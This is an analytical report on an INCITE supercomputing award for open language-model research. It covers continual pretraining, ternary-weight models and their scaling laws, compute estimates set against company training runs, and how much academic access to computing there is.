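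Replay required extra compute in these experiments, so the group could compare it with using the same compute to train a larger model. According to the curves it fitted to the four model sizes, 25 percent replay was a better use of compute than adding parameters, but raising replay from 25 to 50 percent was a worse one. A 560M model with 50 percent replay roughly matched a 1B model without replay, and the smaller model takes less compute to run after training.

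### Use by other developers

Ibrahim and colleagues name two models whose developers used parts of the recipe. The final training stage of Zamba, a 7B model, used 50 billion high-quality tokens with rewarming and 60 percent replay, and its MMLU score improved. Ibrahim and Quentin Anthony worked on both Zamba and the 2024 study, so Zamba's result is not independent evidence.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-Coder-V2 by continuing to train an existing model on 6 trillion tokens, with 30 percent replay. This greatly improved the model's programming while keeping most of its general language ability. The result supports replay and the idea behind infinite schedules, but it did not test rewarming, because DeepSeek started from a version saved before the learning rate had fallen. As with the previous model, there was no fully retrained version for comparison.

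The evidence from outside the group is less favourable to rewarming. Saurabh Garg and colleagues studied how to update CLIP models as new data arrived over several years. Ibrahim and colleagues cite that work as a replication of their techniques, but *Beyond Cosine Decay* reports that Garg's team found rewarming tended to reduce final performance and recommended resuming from the constant phase of a schedule. Rewarming may still be the best choice for a developer who can only download a finished model, while one who controls the first training run can avoid it by saving an earlier version.

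### Scaling laws and three-valued models

The 2022 plan was to measure how large multimodal models improve with size, data and computing. The clearest scaling-law work that followed, *Spectra* (Kaushal, Vaidhya and colleagues, 2024), is about an unusual kind of language model. The paper credits Summit time from both the INCITE award and SummitPLUS.

When a language model generates text, moving its parameters from memory to the processor often takes longer than the arithmetic. Developers therefore compress models after training, but quality drops sharply below about 4 bits per parameter. The Spectra team instead trained models from the start with most of their weights (the parameters that multiply a layer's inputs) limited to −1, 0 or 1. Each of these weights needs only about 1.58 bits (log₂3), compared with 16 for an ordinary weight.

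During training, the software keeps an unrounded copy of each weight so that small corrections can accumulate. At every step it divides the weights in a matrix by their average absolute size and rounds each result to −1, 0 or 1, whichever is nearest. If the average is 0.02, a weight of 0.013 becomes 0.65 and rounds to 1, while a weight of 0.008 becomes 0.4 and rounds to 0. The finished model needs only the rounded values and the average for each matrix.

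The team trained three-valued and ordinary models in nine sizes from 99M to 3.9B parameters, all on the same 300 billion tokens, and also compressed the ordinary ones to 3, 4, 6 and 8 bits. That made 54 models. The largest three-valued model roughly matched the ordinary model with the same number of parameters on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks while taking up about a sixth of the memory. It was worse at predicting web text, and it showed as much stereotyping as the ordinary 3.9B model.

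Kaushal and colleagues fitted a scaling law to each family, with N as the number of parameters:

Three-valued: L = 1.76 + 185/N^0.26
Ordinary: L = 1.67 + 159/N^0.26

The team's formulas do not support its conclusion that the difference becomes insignificant as models grow. The terms containing N shrink towards zero, but the constants 1.76 and 1.67 remain, so the three-valued loss stays at least 5 percent higher at any size. The team calculates a gap of about 7 percent at 15.6B parameters and 6 percent at 330B, both far beyond the largest model it trained. The case for three-valued models rests on memory, because the larger ones performed better than ordinary models with the same number of bits.

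A follow-up added the amount of data to the formula. Vaidhya, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Spectra 1.1*, used Frontier to train three-valued models of 99M to 1.1B parameters on 20 to 150 billion tokens. With N in millions of parameters and D in billions of tokens, they found:

L = 2.19 + 4.73/N^0.32 + 5.18/D^0.81

They conclude that more data lowers the loss more effectively than more parameters, since D has the larger exponent. But a larger exponent also means that the benefit of adding data shrinks faster as the data grows. For a 1.1B model trained on 150 billion tokens, the formula predicts that doubling the parameters would lower the loss by 0.10 and doubling the data by only 0.04, for about the same extra computing. At that model size, doubling the data is better only below roughly 46 billion tokens. More data still has a practical advantage, because a larger model needs more computing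 every time someone uses it.

The team then trained models of 1.5B, 2.5B and 3.6B parameters on 1.2 trillion tokens. These models scored higher on MMLU than the earlier Spectra models of similar size, which were trained on a quarter as much text. The team had also switched to a different mix of sources, including web pages selected for educational value, so the quantity of text may not be the main reason for the higher scores.

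Vaidhya and colleagues also worked out how to store the weights compactly. Five three-valued weights have 3^5 = 243 possible combinations, which fit into the 256 values of one byte, so each weight takes 1.6 bits. On a laptop, this reduced the memory for a 3.9B model from 8.0 to 1.4 gigabytes.

Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026) report in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* that the usual format for three-valued models packs five weights into a byte. These Intel researchers examined 29 such models and found that up to 51.5 percent of the weights were zero. They proposed using one bit to mark whether a weight is zero and, if it is not, a second bit for its sign. This took less space in 26 of the 29 models. Their work shows that developers have kept building three-valued models, but it does not show that Spectra was the reason.

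Jitsev, the co-investigator from Jülich and LAION, did not co-author either Summit study of continual pretraining or either Spectra paper. CERC-AAI Lab's project page also lists no paper by Jitsev or LAION, but the page appears to date from 2024 and would not show later work.

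## Open academic access to computing: the claim and the resources behind it

In India Education Diary's *Université de Montréal's Professor bags a big U.S. prize honour*, Rish calls the award a step towards "democratising artificial intelligence" and showing that "universities and open source communities can compete in this field".

When she announced the award, Biderman made the more modest point that academics and non-profit researchers often find it "very challenging" to get enough computing for this kind of work. She saw good signs for open research in the award and in BigScience, an international collaboration that trained a large open language model on a French public supercomputer in 2022. Together made the strongest claim when it released the first RedPajama models in May 2023, predicting that larger open collaborations would produce the best AI systems of the future.

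None of them explained what competing would require. A university could match companies' small models and still be far behind their best ones. The project page, *Scalable Foundation Models for Transferrable Generalist AI*, also argues that if large multimodal models are public, outside researchers can study their strengths and weaknesses. This argument doesn't depend on competing, because a model that trails the leaders can still be useful for such research, though findings about a small model may not hold for a much larger one.

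### Computing time, weights and data

People use "access" here to mean at least three things. The first is computing time, which INCITE gives researchers. The second is a model's parameters, or weights, and a model whose developer publishes them is called open-weight. The third is the training data and code, which far fewer developers publish.

Researchers who have only a model's weights can run it, tune it and examine its internal workings. They can't see its training data, so they can't check, for example, whether it included the answers to a benchmark. Researchers who also have the data and code can check this, and can change one thing and retrain the model if they have the computing time.

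The RedPajama-INCITE release gave outsiders the weights, the dataset and the training recipe, but not the computing power. The European Open Source AI Index, which assesses openness item by item, lists good data documentation for the 7B chat model but no paper, although Weber and colleagues described the base model's training in 2024. Anyone may repeat that training, but the original run used 3,072 V100 GPUs, and few universities have comparable hardware.

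### How much computing the award provided

A rough calculation shows how far the award could go. It needs two assumptions: that a V100 can do at most 125 trillion 16-bit operations (additions or multiplications) a second, and that training runs at 30 percent of that peak. The 5.94 million V100-hours then come to:

5.94 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 8 × 10²³ operations

The usual estimate for training a language model is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the software works out the corrections. A 7B model trained on 1 trillion tokens therefore needs:

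6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² ≈ 4.2 × 10²² operations

That is about 5 percent of the award, so the team could have trained 19 such models, or one 65B model, the size of Meta's largest LLaMA, on 2 trillion tokens. These estimates don't account for Summit's small GPU memory and slow connections, which would have made the 65B model much harder to train.

The 30 percent figure is the least certain part of the estimate. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) reports 52 to 64 trillion operations a second for each of 4,096 GPUs on Frontier, or 27 to 33 percent of the nominal peak. Summit probably did worse. At 30 percent, the last 200 billion tokens of the RedPajama 7B run would have taken less than a day, yet Together released the finished model a month after the preview. Queues, restarts and testing could explain much of that month, but so could low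 speed. At 10 percent, the award would come to 2.7 × 10²³ operations, and the 7B model would have used 16 percent of it.

By the same rule, the five 9.6B models in the continual pretraining experiments needed about 10²³ operations. Those runs and the two RedPajama models used a fifth of the award, assuming 30 percent utilisation and that all of them ran on INCITE time. The rest went to smaller experiments, tests and failed runs, or the team left it unused.

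### Comparison with company training runs

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimates how much computing went into training well-known models. The last column below shows each figure divided by the 8 × 10²³ operations estimated for the award.

| Training run | Year | Operations | Multiple of the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 2023 | 4.2 × 10²² | 0.05 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 26 |
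| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 190 |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 570 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 620 |

The company figures vary in quality. Epoch AI has high confidence in its estimate for Grok-3 but calls the one for Claude Opus 4 speculative. It calculated GPT-4's from the hardware and the length of the training run, and rates it as low precision. Even if that estimate is off by a factor of two or three, GPT-4 would still have taken many times the whole award.

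The gap has since widened. According to Epoch AI, training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest known run is Grok 4, released in July 2025. On that trend, the largest run a year later would have taken about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, some 3,000 times the award's compute, though this is an extrapolation rather than an estimate for any actual model.

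It is fairer to compare a year's allocation with a company's total capacity than with a single training run. The award equals about 680 V100s running for a year. If an H100, a later Nvidia GPU, is eight times as fast, that is 85 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that the data centre can do that many runs each month. At that rate, it could have done the computing in Rish's award in about an hour and a half.

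Rish's claim fails if competing means training models as large as the companies' best, but it holds up better for 7B models. Meta's LLaMA-7B and the RedPajama 7B base model were both trained on about 1 trillion tokens, so they needed similar amounts of computing. The INCITE award provided many times that amount, so the RedPajama model's lower scores must have had causes other than a lack of computing.

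### Other university language models

Abhinav Bhatele's project at the University of Maryland, which won INCITE time for 2024, also aims to democratise AI. According to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Democratizing AI by Training Deployable Open-source Language Models*, Bhatele, Tom Goldstein and Harshitha Menon proposed to make training more efficient on large numbers of GPUs, look for alternatives to the standard transformer, and tune the resulting models for tasks such as making scientific software run on different machines. They wanted models that need less memory and can vary how much computing they use, so that small academic labs could work with them. A lab without many GPUs may get more from such models than from the large general ones Rish planned.

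The 2025 model by Geiping and colleagues fits that description. Bhatele and Goldstein are co-authors and the team trained it on Frontier, so the Maryland allocation probably supplied the time. The model has 3.5 billion parameters in only eight layers. Two layers convert the text into an internal form e, four form a block that the model applies again and again, and two turn the result into a prediction. Each pass through the block R updates an internal state s:

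sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

With 32 passes, the text goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, but the computer stores only eight. A user can choose more passes for a hard question and fewer for an easy one. The researchers varied the number of passes at random during training to prepare the model for this.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model got 42 percent right with 32 passes under the more lenient marking, and none with one pass. The first OLMo 7B model got 7 percent, and the later OLMo 2, trained on five times as many tokens as Geiping's model, got 66 percent. The researchers also trained a version without repetition, which got 2 percent after 180 billion tokens, compared with 10 percent for the repeating model. This shows that repetition has an effect, but not that it is a better use of computing than a bigger model, because each token took roughly nine times as much computing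 in the repeating version.

Training the model took about 1.5 × 10²³ operations, roughly what a 32B transformer would have needed and almost four times as many as the RedPajama 7B run. At the reported speed of 1 to 1.2 million tokens a second, the run would have needed about 100,000 node-hours, a sixth of Maryland's Frontier award.

Geiping and colleagues had enough computing for only one large run, so they could not test alternatives to their mixture of training data. Their first attempt stalled because the model's internal state became the same for every token. In the second, the model learned to ignore the repeated passes. The third worked, and ran in 21 segments of up to 12 hours, mostly in early December 2024. They also had to write their own software to get around a fault in the connections between the AMD chips. A company would face many of the same problems but could make more attempts.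 The Maryland researchers and their partners released the data, the code and a selection of snapshots, so other groups can avoid repeating the failures.

### Limits of the awards

Competition for INCITE time has increased. For 2024, the committee chose 75 projects from 108 proposals, according to HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects*. For 2026, it chose 75 from 143 (INCITE, 2025). The success rate fell from 69 to 52 percent, slightly below the rate when Rish's team won. The 2026 applicants asked for more than 141 million node-hours, nearly a million per proposal. The programme reserves a tenth of its time for researchers within ten years of their doctorate, and 14 of them won awards.

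Researchers who don't win an INCITE award have few other sources of as much computing. A typical award on Frontier or Argonne's largest machine, Aurora, is 500,000 to 1 million node-hours, according to ALCF. Katherine Riley, who speaks for the programme at ALCF, says INCITE awards are "substantially larger than available elsewhere". The US government started a pilot of a National AI Research Resource in 2024, with help from companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Reviewers approved 50 projects in the first round, but the pilot had room for only 35, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. Eight of the 35 went to Department of Energy machines, including Summit.

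INCITE's timetable is slow for AI research. According to OLCF's *DOE's INCITE program seeks proposals for 2027 to advance science and engineering* (2026), applicants for 2027 had to submit by 15 June 2026, so they were planning up to 18 months ahead. Rish's team wrote its original proposal eight months before Meta published LLaMA, then spent part of its time replicating LLaMA, which it could not have planned. The team was evidently free to change its research plans but not its machine, whose V100s were already more than five years old. Frontier, which dates from 2022, will be the same age during the 2027 awards.

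The technical requirements also favour teams that are already skilled at using supercomputers. Newcomers can ask the facilities for a small amount of computing time to prepare their code, which is probably the most useful route for a university group with no such experience.

All of this depends on a single government department, the US Department of Energy. Rish was the only winner based in Canada in 2023, and a foreign team has no say in what the department decides to support. The department's priority is science, and none of the ten projects that INCITE highlighted for 2026 is a general-purpose language model, though a University of Michigan team received 1 million node-hours on Aurora for foundation models of materials. The department's newer AI programme, the Genesis Mission, had 297 projects in its first year, all in AI for science, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis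 Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

### The case for open data and methods

Supporters of the project can reply that a university doesn't need a company's budget to influence the field. Their best example is the RedPajama dataset, which developers had used for MPT, OpenLLaMA and OpenAlpaca within weeks of its release. By June 2023, Together counted more than 100 models trained on it. That influence is much greater than one would expect from the benchmark scores of the two Summit models.

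The dataset is better evidence for sharing data than for giving universities supercomputers, because Summit was used only to train models on it after it was finished. The continual pretraining research is a stronger argument for the award, since its comparisons needed several large models. Updating models with less computing power lets a university do more with an allocation, but companies such as OpenAI and Google can use the same method with far more of it, so the gap between them and universities remains.

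### Open-weight models in late 2026

Open-weight models did become competitive. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) checked when a publicly available closed model had first matched each leading open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have had stronger private models, so the real gaps could be larger.

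Companies trained both of these open-weight models. Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, and has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Together's prediction about open collaborations has therefore not come true so far, even among models that anyone can download.

A university that can download a model of that size may not be able to use it. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone take up 1.5 terabytes, which would have filled the GPU memory of 16 Summit nodes. RedPajama-INCITE-3B ran on a single RTX 2070, a gaming graphics card.
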